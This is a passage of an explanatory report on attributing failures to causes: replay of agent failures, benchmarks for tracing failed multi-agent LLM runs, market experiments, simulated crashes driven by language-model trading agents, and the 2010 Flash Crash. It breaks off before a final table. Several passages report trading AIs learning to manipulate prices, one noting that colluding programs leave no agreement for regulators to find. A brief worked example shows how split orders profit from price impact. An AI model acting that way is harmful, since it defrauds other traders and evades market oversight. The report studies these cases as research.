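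Stronger agents may also produce fewer failures suitable for replay. In a pilot with a more capable agent, Canale and Soulis collected 210 first attempts at retail tasks and found only three failures that recurred in at least two of three attempts. When they repeated the agent's own actions in those three runs, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so a different action had little room to improve the success rate.

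### When replay works well

Canale and Soulis's main experiment avoided most of these problems. The simulated shop always responded to the same action in the same way. Before changing anything, the program re-executed the recorded steps and checked that every response matched the original exactly. Success was unambiguous because a checker compared the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent. The researchers kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five replays from the agent's first irreversible action.

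Under these conditions, replacing a single action could have a large effect. Thirteen language models each proposed one replacement action per failure, and the best model's proposals raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average. There were five failures that none of the models could repair. Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action cannot correct.

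One of their cases comes close to justifying a claim about a single action. An agent issued the right refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. With the original email, four of five continuations failed. With a replacement, none of five did. If these were the exact rates, the earlier formula would put the probability that the email was a but-for cause at:

(0.8 − 0) / 0.8 = 1

Five continuations are too few to establish that, because an action with a true failure rate of 45% would still produce no failures in five continuations about 5% of the time. If the experimenter ran 60 and none failed, the highest plausible failure rate would drop to about 5%. If continuations from the original email still failed 80% of the time, the probability that the email was a but-for cause would be at least 0.94. A reviewer could then reasonably name the email as a cause of the failure, relative to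 the replacement.

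## Failure logs labelled by people and models

Engineers who cannot replay a failed run have to work from its log. Researchers have built benchmarks to test how well language models do this. The model reads the log of a failed multi-agent run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. An answer counts as correct if it matches the human experts' label, so the score depends on how the experts define "decisive" as well as on how well the model reads the log.

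### Which step is decisive?

Suppose the online shop wants to match a rival's price for a kettle, which is £41. Five agents do the work, and the log has five steps:

1. The planner assigns the job but misspells the kettle's name.
2. The researcher finds the right kettle anyway, but reports its price as £14.
3. The pricing agent drafts a change to £14.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the draft with the rival's page, approves it without opening the page.
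5. The publisher puts the new price on the website, and the shop sells 300 kettles at a loss.

The earliest error is step 1, although it did no harm. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is step 2, because the later agents would then have passed on the right price. Correcting step 4 would also have saved the run, so both steps are but-for causes, and step 2 counts as decisive only because it came first.

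The formal version of this test is flawed because, after correcting a step, it also makes the later actions correct. Taken literally, that makes step 1 decisive, since a run with a correct first step and correct later steps succeeds. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* by letting the run continue from the corrected step.

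A third definition is based on when failure became inevitable, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also treats as part of diagnosis. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, formally define this point as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the kettle log that is step 5, since until then the publisher could still have noticed the odd price. In practice, they also consider each agent's role. If a checker is supposed to catch an error, they treat the run as recoverable until the checker misses it, so they would choose step 4.

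| Definition | Decisive step |
|---|---|
| Earliest error | 1, the misspelled name |
| Earliest error whose correction would reverse the failure | 2, the misread price |
| Failure inevitable, given each agent's role | 4, the missed check |
| Failure inevitable in the strict sense | 5, the publication |

The choice of step 4 depends on the checker's duty to open the rival's page. If nobody had given it that instruction, the same actions would have had the same effects, but the label would move to another step. This definition therefore mixes what caused the loss with who is responsible for it.

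When a failure combines independent mistakes, such as a wrong price and a wrong delivery date, no single correction fixes it. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. A reviewer then has to measure partial failure, which can mean deciding whether a wrong price is worse than a wrong date.

### Scores on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them working on questions that required web research. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first, and settled these by discussion. They did not rerun the tasks with the errors corrected, so each label relies on their judgement of what a correction would have changed.

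In 2025, GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, did best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of cases) and at naming the right step when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Choosing steps at random would have scored about 11.6%, averaged the same way. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models. The long logs average 29 steps and the short ones 9:

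| Model | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

In 2025, GPT-4o's best step score on the long logs was 8.8%, so the improvement is large. The exact figures are less certain. All the scores are multiples of 1/28 or 1/63, which suggests that the researchers tested only 28 long logs and 63 short ones. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the 28 long logs (95% interval about 24% to 58%), one more than Opus 5. Stronger models have come out since.

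A better procedure can help as much as a better model. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o in a program that traces how information passes between agents and looks for loops in which the agents make no progress. The program picks up to four candidate steps, and GPT-4o then judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run. This method found the labelled step in 32.8% of the long logs and 50.0% of the short ones, compared with 5.2% and 15.9% when GPT-4o just read the whole log.

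Some of that gain may come from matching the experts' habits. When several corrections seem sufficient, the program applies fixed rules about responsibility, such as how to choose between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the agent that carried it out. These rules can raise the score without identifying causes any better.

All three of the 2025 methods made many mistakes about individual runs. But across the long logs taken together, each correctly identified the agent that the experts blamed most often, which is enough to decide which agent to improve first.

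### What an incomplete log hides

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. If an agent does not act on a warning, a reader cannot tell whether the warning reached it. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from such logs.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three agent systems, including one that repairs software. Each log includes the agents' inputs (their instructions and the messages and tool results they received) and a description of the system. With full logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, the scores fell to about 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy.

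These evaluations gave the model either the correct answer to the task or a list of which software tests had passed. Without this information, step accuracy was 26.1%. Reviewers of a real incident usually know that something failed, but they may not know what a successful run would have produced.

Replay raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. A program took up to three candidate steps, altered the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and ran the system forward. It checked only the next three steps, so it could confirm that the agent's behaviour improved locally, but not that the task would have succeeded.

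Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, in which a central agent directs several specialists. The model found the decisive step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad early plan often causes no visible problems until later work fails. Reviewers who rely on such a model could therefore miss the early decisions that affected the rest of the run.

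### People with several AI advisers

People also find it hard to trace a bad result to the right decision. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many of five aircraft to send to defend a carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended a number for defence and another recommended a number for attack. The researchers analysed 26 players who each played six games, giving 130 pairs of consecutive games.

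The timing of the defence mattered most, and the timing of the attack had a smaller effect. Players tended to score higher when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended launching them all immediately.

Players who kept the same defence often switched from an early attack to a late one after a bad game, but usually kept an early attack after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference). After heavy losses, players also moved towards more cautious strategies overall (p = 0.043), although a less cautious defence would typically have helped. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

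The behaviour fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The researchers collected the players' own explanations but did not analyse them, so a player who delayed the attack may have been experimenting or trying to keep aircraft in reserve. The "best" defence is the one that scored highest in these games, and nobody proved that it was optimal. Every player had two advisers and delayed feedback. Without a comparison group that had one adviser or immediate feedback, the experiment cannot show that either feature caused the mistakes.

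The experts who label logs have more time than a player with 30 seconds per decision, and they can reread the record. But they know how the run ended, and they have no replay to show whether they chose the wrong step.

### Weak models or unclear labels?

Low step scores could mean that models are poor at the task, or that many failures have no single correct answer. The strongest support for the second explanation comes from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

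These percentages make it possible to estimate how well one expert predicts another. Per 1,000 marked steps, the experts made about 1,603 marks, and each mark could match one from either of the other two experts:

(2 × 278 + 6 × 162) / (2 × 1,603) = 0.48

If one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague had marked it too was about 48%. The experts disagreed partly about how many steps to mark, since there was no limit, and partly about what the agents should have done. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The two would then blame different steps even if they agreed on everything that happened.

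In and colleagues conclude from such results that the poor scores in earlier tests came from the benchmarks and not from a lack of ability in the models. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They asked each model for several answers, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' ranking. The models did much better than random rankings, but those are easy to beat, and comparing the models with another expert would be a better test.

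TraceElephant allows a rough version of that comparison. Before discussing doubtful cases, its experts had an agreement of 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level that chance would produce. If the scale treats any two different steps as a complete disagreement, and two experts would pick the same step by chance 5% of the time, their actual rate of agreement on steps was:

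1 − (1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.66

Two experts thus chose the same step in about two-thirds of cases, while GPT-4o matched the final label in 30.3%. Unclear labels can explain why a model scores below 100%, but not why GPT-4o did less than half as well as a second expert. Scores on Who&When also improved between 2025 and 2026, which shows that the labels contain information that better models can recover.

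Zheng and colleagues looked for that information inside the models. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads each step. The probe scores every step, and the step with the highest score is its answer. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the best prompt found the labelled step in 14.3% of the short logs and the probe found it in 47.6%. On the long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The researchers then altered the model's processing so that its internal signals had more influence on its answer, which raised the model's accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs and 10.7% on the long ones.

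Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failing step than their answers reveal. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not, so the probe could also have learned the experts' labelling habits. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with no language model that is trained on labelled logs and ranks steps by the words and word fragments in them. It found the labelled step in 37.5% of 126 short Who&When logs, while the probes for Zheng and colleagues' seven models scored between 36.5% and 47.6% on short logs. The two studies divided the logs differently, but much of what the probes detected may have been patterns in the wording. Zheng and colleagues also studied only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may state more of what they encode.

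The same program found 90.9% of the errors in a separate set of 6,257 logs in which researchers had planted an error at a known step, but only 27.1% of the labelled steps in TraceElephant. This gap is weak evidence about how clear the labels are, because planted errors may also be easier to find from traces they leave in the wording. The program still found 86.8% of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the words that carry the content. When they tested it on agent systems it had not trained on, it found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have scored by always naming the last step.

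Both explanations are partly right. The models of 2025 missed steps that experts could agree on, and later models and methods have identified many of them. Better models will not remove all of the remaining error, because experts who use different definitions or expect different plans will choose different steps. A model that matches every label in a benchmark could have learned only one group's convention.

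A short list of candidate steps is more useful to a reviewer than a single step. Duan and colleagues' program ranked the labelled step first in 37.5% of the short Who&When logs, and in its top three in 77.8%. Where replay is possible, engineers can test three steps with far less work than a whole run would take.

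## Experiments and simulations in markets

Nobody can replay a live market, so researchers either run randomised trials, giving a change to participants chosen at random, or build simulated markets. But participants in a trial compete for the same goods at the same prices, so a change for some of them also affects the rest.

### When a trial affects both groups

Suppose 200 people want a ride on a busy evening, but drivers can provide only 100 rides. The ride company gives a coupon to a random half of the riders. Those riders take 60 rides and the others take 40, so the coupon appears to increase rides by 50%. But if everyone got the coupon, riders would still take 100 rides. Without any coupons, each half would have taken about 50, so the coupon only moved about ten rides from one group to the other.

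Interference occurs when one participant's treatment affects other participants' outcomes, and trading agents can cause it. If a fund gives half of its accounts a program that sells faster, those accounts may sell before the others and get better prices. The trial would then show a gain that disappears when every account uses the program.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) divides the effect of a treatment into two parts. The direct effect is the average change in a participant's own outcome when only that participant's treatment changes. The indirect effect is the total change in everyone else's outcomes. Their sum approximates the global effect, which compares treating everyone with treating no one.

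In the example, a coupon raises a rider's chance of getting a ride from 40% to 60%, so the direct effect is 0.2 rides. The number of rides is fixed, so the other riders together lose 0.2 rides and the total effect is zero.

Munro and colleagues proved that an ordinary randomised trial in a large market correctly estimates the direct effect, even when participants affect one another through prices. It cannot estimate the indirect effect, and the usual confidence intervals for the direct effect are not exact. Both problems require estimates of price elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to prices. In a market for one good:

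indirect effect = −(effect of price on the outcome) × (effect of treatment on excess demand) / (effect of price on excess demand)

Excess demand is demand minus supply. Suppose fares can now rise, and each extra dollar reduces demand by 0.1 rides per rider and brings out enough drivers for another 0.1. Excess demand then falls by 0.2 per dollar. The coupon raises it by 0.2, so the indirect effect is:

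−(−0.1) × 0.2 / (−0.2) = −0.1

The total effect is 0.1 rides per rider, half the direct effect. Giving all 200 riders a coupon would add about 20 rides, compared with the 40 one would estimate from the trial alone.

The researchers propose estimating the elasticities by adding small random changes to the prices that participants face. Their method assumes that participants affect one another only through prices, and that prices settle where supply roughly equals demand. Both assumptions may fail during a crash, when traders also respond to how fast the price is falling.

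### Trials that point the wrong way

Interference can make a profitable change look harmful. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, studied trials in which a platform raises the price of some listings and compares them with the rest. Customers who would have paid the higher price can book a cheaper listing instead, so the trial overstates how many bookings the platform would lose if it raised all its prices.

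Suppose a platform sells 2,000 bookings at $100 each, and each costs $50 to provide. Its profit is $100,000. If it raised every price by $1, it would lose 20 bookings and make 1,980 × $51 = $100,980, which is $980 more.

The platform instead tests the increase on half of its listings. Those listings lose 30 bookings, and the other half gains 20. The more expensive half makes 970 × $51 = $49,470, and the cheaper half makes 1,020 × $50 = $51,000. The platform doubles the $1,530 difference to cover the whole market and predicts a loss of $3,060.

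Johari and colleagues showed that this error can make a profitable price rise look unprofitable, but on average not the reverse. A trial that favours a price rise is therefore more trustworthy than one that rejects it. For small price changes, the researchers can remove the bias if the platform splits its listings equally between the two prices, because each half then affects the other in the same way.

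They also applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb in major American cities. In every market, a trial that randomised listings could have given the wrong sign for the effect. This shows that the error is plausible at realistic values, but it does not show that Airbnb made it.

### Switching the whole market

In a switchback experiment, a company repeatedly turns a change on and off for the whole market and compares the periods, which avoids comparing participants who compete with each other. The ride company would find that riders take 100 rides on busy evenings with or without the coupon.

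The main weakness of switchback experiments is carry-over, in which one period affects the next. The statistician William Cochran formally discussed this risk in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). Suppose an exchange alternates between two trading rules every hour, and the effect of each switch takes 20 minutes to build up or fade at a steady rate. On average, hours under the new rule show five-sixths of its effect and hours under the old rule still show one-sixth, so the measured difference is only two-thirds of the true effect. Ignoring the first 20 minutes of each hour removes this error but discards a third of the data.

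Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how carry-over between periods affects the error in systems whose dependence on the past fades exponentially. Without carry-over, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment. With carry-over, a standard design achieves only T^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes an experiment 1,000 times as long instead of 100 times. Leaving out data from the start of each period almost restores the faster rate.

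Precision depends on how many times the experimenter assigns a treatment, so recording more trades does not solve the problem. An exchange that switches every hour makes 24 assignments a day, whether it records a thousand trades or a million. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) shows that the length of the periods and how much data is excluded determine how many useful comparisons remain. Experimenters also need to know how long carry-over lasts, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of preliminary experiments to find out.

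*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchback experiments when carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. They are therefore poorly suited to studying crashes, which can alter prices and holdings long after the period in which they start. They also measure the average effect of a rule or policy, and only someone who controls a market can switch all of it.

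### The price path nobody observes

A trader who wants to know the effect of one order has to account for price impact, the tendency of buying to push a price up and selling to push it down. In some markets, traders can calculate the immediate impact. Many digital assets, for example, trade through automated market makers, which hold a pool of two assets and set the price with a formula, commonly one that keeps the product of the two amounts constant.

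Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $2 million, so a token costs $2,000. Ignoring fees, a trader who pays in $20,000 receives about 9.9 tokens. The order leaves the pool with $2.02 million and 990.1 tokens and raises the price by 2%, to about $2,040.

That calculation covers only the moment of the trade. Other traders may buy because the price rose, or they may have been about to buy anyway. The trader cannot observe how the price would have moved without the order. The price just before the order does not show this, because the price might have changed even without the trade, perhaps because of the same news that prompted it.

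The fund that tosses a coin each morning can estimate its order's average impact, but slowly. Suppose the order lowers the closing price by 0.1%, and daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. The fund would need 1,568 days with the order and 1,568 without it, according to the earlier sample-size formula. That is more than 12 years of trading.

An order's effect can also depend on the orders around it. Suppose an order's lasting impact in dollars is the square root of the number of units traded. An agent buys four units in separate orders, and each order raises the price by $1, from $100 to $104 in total. It pays an average of about $102 per unit. It then sells all four in one order, which lowers the price by only $2, and receives about $103 per unit. Each order looks ordinary, but the agent has made about $4 by moving the price.

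Reinforcement learning agents can learn to manipulate prices without anyone intending it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), an agent trained in a simulated market with nonlinear price impact learned to profit from manipulation. It had no model of the price impact and relatively little data, but it succeeded as long as prices were not too volatile.

### What a track record can show

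Investors usually judge a trading strategy by its record. A common measure is the Sharpe ratio, the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether the average return could be due to luck, analysts calculate a t-statistic and often look for a value of about 2. If returns are independent from year to year, then:

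t = Sharpe ratio × √years

years needed = (2 / 0.5)² = 16

After 16 years, the t-statistic would average 2, so the strategy would have only about an even chance of passing the test. An 80% chance would take about 31 years, and few trading agents will use the same model for that long.

The profit or loss on a single trade gives almost no evidence about whether an agent's policy is good. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 that makes 250 independent trades a year has a Sharpe ratio per trade of 0.5 / √250, or about 0.03. If its returns are normally distributed, it makes money on 51.3% of its trades, compared with 50% for a strategy with no advantage.

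A track record also measures the trader's profit, not the trader's effect on the market. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows how different these can be with a simple model:

return = β × (direction of the last price move) + news

Here β is positive if trend followers dominate and negative if most traders bet against the last move. Reversing its sign doesn't change the distribution of single-period returns or the volume of trading, so the two markets have the same volatility. But if the magnitude of β equals the standard deviation of the news, the price keeps moving in the same direction 84% of the time when trend followers dominate. A run of falls then lasts 6.3 periods on average, compared with 1.2 periods when most traders bet against the last move.

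Trend followers in the model sell as the price falls, so an agent that can exit in two steps never has more than two bad periods in a row. Its record shows only brief losses, but its selling helps prolong the fall for everyone else.

A regulator can distinguish the markets by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. By Aldridge's formula, 27 periods are enough for an error rate of 5% when the feedback is as strong as the news, and about 2,700 are enough when it is a tenth as strong. The test assumes that the feedback stays constant, and it measures the combined effect of all traders, not the effect of any one trader.

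### Simulated crashes with language-model agents

In a simulation, a researcher can run the same market with and without the agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) did this with agents based on three language models. They first asked the models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded in response to price changes alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of its answers when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

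The simulated agents bought and sold with the measured probabilities. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The market also had value traders, who bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Each share of net selling lowered the price by $0.0004, or by up to five times that when the market was volatile.

In one test, a large seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In another, it sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, which produced a crash about the size of the 2010 Flash Crash. The table shows how far the price fell at its lowest point, averaged over 50 runs:

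| Agents | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 based on Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 based on Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 based on DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Each comparison used the same random noise and the same sale, so adding the agents caused the extra fall in the simulator. But this is the joint effect of 400 agents with the same policy, and it doesn't show what any one of their orders did. A single agent's sale of 300 shares immediately lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. Its later effect depends on whether that drop makes other agents sell. A researcher could measure that later effect by repeating a run with the same noise but without that sale, but Wang and Saxena compared whole populations of agents.

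They also added a trading pause modelled on the one American exchanges use for large stocks. The price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stopped for five minutes if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pause reduced the larger fall from 17.3% to 12.9% but made no difference to the smaller one.

The researchers then varied their assumptions:

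| Setting | Smaller sale, no agents | Smaller sale, 400 DeepSeek agents | Larger sale, no agents | Larger sale, 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (30 runs) | 2.6% | 6.6% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 2.6% | 24.2% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Half as much value trading | 5.1% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much value trading | 1.3% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Price impact does not rise with volatility | 2.6% | 4.3% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
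| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 2.6% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 13.3% |

The agents deepened the larger crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 settings the researchers tried, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The size also depends on how agents place orders. When each agent split its sale into four parts, the larger crash was 11.2% instead of 17.3%.

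Each model gave only nine answers per situation, which adds to the uncertainty. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the smaller sale led to a fall of at least 5% in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. The value traders are also unrealistic because they know the asset is worth exactly $100, whereas buyers in a real crash cannot be sure that a falling price is too low.

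### Leverage and order flow in a bitcoin simulator

Researchers can rarely tell from real market data which of several conditions made a crash worse, because those conditions change together. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated the bitcoin futures market in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*. They used data on 66 sharp falls between 2020 and 2024 and asked a language model how four types of trader would behave. The simulated market crashed in 88 of 500 runs (17.6%), each with 100 traders.

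The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted a crash from conditions shortly before it. Reducing their leverage measure by one standard deviation, within limits, lowered the predicted crash rate to 13.6%, a relative fall of 22.8%. The same change in directional pressure, the balance between aggressive buying and selling, lowered it by only 1%.

These results are not direct evidence for favouring limits on borrowing over limits on selling, because the variables do not directly measure borrowing or selling. The researchers calculated "leverage" from the speed and acceleration of the price, divided by its volatility, without any data on borrowing. Directional pressure covers the period before the fall, when the traders in the crash runs were buying more than they were selling, so reducing it is not the same as easing the later sell-off.

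The regression also holds order-book imbalance fixed while varying directional pressure. But the researchers calculated that imbalance from the same trades, so it may account for some of the effect of directional pressure. They did not rerun the simulator with less leverage or less pressure, which would have been a more direct test.

The crash rate depends on how the simulated traders behave. It was 17.6% with values suggested by the language model, 15.2% with values from earlier studies and 0.8% with a broad range of random values. The simulator also makes price impact proportional to net order flow and does not let traders copy one another. Pham and colleagues therefore limit their causal claims to the simulator.

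### Speculators that learn to plan

Goldstein and Dou, who produced the Wharton simulations mentioned earlier with Ji, study trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and updates the estimates after each result. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Goldstein describes how programs that only react to past results learned to trade less aggressively, which raised their joint profits. They did so in two ways, depending on how noisy the market was.

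In quiet markets, the programs learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and prompt the others to trade aggressively too. In noisy markets, they assigned credit wrongly. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program lowered its estimate of that kind of trade's value and eventually stopped trying it. Competition fell in both kinds of market, although the programs in the noisy ones had not learned to punish each other.

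In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) reports that trading programs that could plan ahead learned to manipulate prices when trend following was strong. After good news, they bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value, then gradually sold to traders who were following the trend. They did this without communicating, so a regulator might find no agreement to manipulate the price.

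Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because AI agents, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in an experiment. But a program that behaves the same way in both settings can still get different results if the other traders, the rules or the strength of trend following differ. Results may also depend on the program used, since Wang and Saxena's three language models responded differently to the same falls in price. Researchers cannot yet use market data to test whether the results carry over because, as Goldstein notes, they do not know which traders use which algorithms.

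## Official investigations of a market crash and a blackout

Official investigators can demand records that researchers such as Goldstein cannot get. They had unusually full records for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and for the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Modern AI agents caused neither event, but in both, automated systems with fixed rules responded to one another in a closed loop, as AI agents may do. The crash inquiry emphasised a single sell order, while the blackout inquiry listed many interacting factors.

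### The Flash Crash of 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on a single exchange in Chicago. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, in an already volatile market, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000, and the E-mini's price had fallen by about 6%.

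At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. By then, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The price soon began to recover, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had started. Some individual shares moved far more. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later.

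Most of this timeline comes from a joint staff report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. According to the report, fast trading firms and other buyers absorbed the first sales, and the fast traders later passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

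The firm's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule works if high volume means that many people want to buy. Here, volume rose partly because the same contracts kept changing hands, so the rule called for faster selling just as buyers were disappearing.

The report implicitly compares the sale with a hypothetical slower one. Its main evidence is another sale by the same firm within the previous year, when the firm combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. Comparing the two selling policies is relevant to the claim that the firm sold in a dangerous way, but this is only one comparison, between days with different market conditions.

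### Rival accounts of the crash

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied that the firm's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. CME Group said they made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the firm sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. Those sales could not have caused the fall, but this argument does not apply to the 35,000 contracts that the firm sold earlier.

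CME Group's percentages are a poor measure of the effect of those earlier sales, because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. The 16 accounts that traded fastest handled over 1.4 million contracts that day but rarely held more than 3,000 at once, according to an earlier version of the same paper (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011). So the firm's sales were small compared with total volume, but more than ten times what the fast traders would hold.

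The low share also fits the program's rule. If volume doubles every minute, selling 9% of the previous minute's volume means selling only 4.5% of the current minute's. The firm's share of sales excludes any selling its orders prompted from other traders.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using data that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade. In 2011 they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by competing with other sellers for the few remaining buyers. They argued that the fast traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the fall unless they had drastically changed their strategy. In the later version of their paper, they found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three previous days.

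That suggests the fast traders kept the same policy, but it does not show that the policy was harmless, because a policy that works in a busy market can do damage in one with few buyers. The paper is also not independent support for the official account, because its preliminary analysis informed the CFTC–SEC report and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

The 2011 figures allow a rough check on whether the sell order was a but-for cause of the crash. While prices were falling, accounts that consistently sold that day sold over 80,000 contracts net, and accounts that consistently bought took only about 50,000. Subtracting the firm's 35,000 contracts leaves net sales of about 45,000, fewer than the buyers took, which suggests that the order was a but-for cause. But this calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way without the order. The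 falling price attracted many of those buyers and may have prompted other people to sell, so both totals would have been different, and trade records cannot show by how much.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they are filled. They alleged that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash by creating a false impression of supply. For part of that day, these orders made up 20% to 29% of the visible sell orders.

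In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this claim with detailed order records from 34 days. They estimated how the price changed in the five seconds after sell orders like Sarao's appeared. A typical batch of 2,400 contracts lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The fall before the trading pause was about 500 basis points, or 37,000 times as much. The estimated effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash.

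These are average effects, mostly from ordinary days, and the same orders could have had a larger effect in a fragile market. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that any of the millions of actions in the market that day, including Sarao's, could have set off the crash. As in the doubling map, so many actions might then be but-for causes that finding one would explain little. They also argue that even if Sarao's orders were a but-for cause, he could not have foreseen the crash, because similar orders on other days did not lead to one. This matters in court because, under American sentencing guidelines, judges count only the financial harm that an offender could reasonably have foreseen.

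Aldrich and colleagues favour the official explanation, and built a simple simulation to support it. Two fast traders follow any sharp price move, and a third agent stands for everyone else, whom the table calls ordinary traders. A crash is a price move of more than 5% within a minute. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, with balanced orders and then with extra selling to represent the firm's program. The last column applies the earlier formula for the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that the extra selling was a but-for cause of a crash that followed it:

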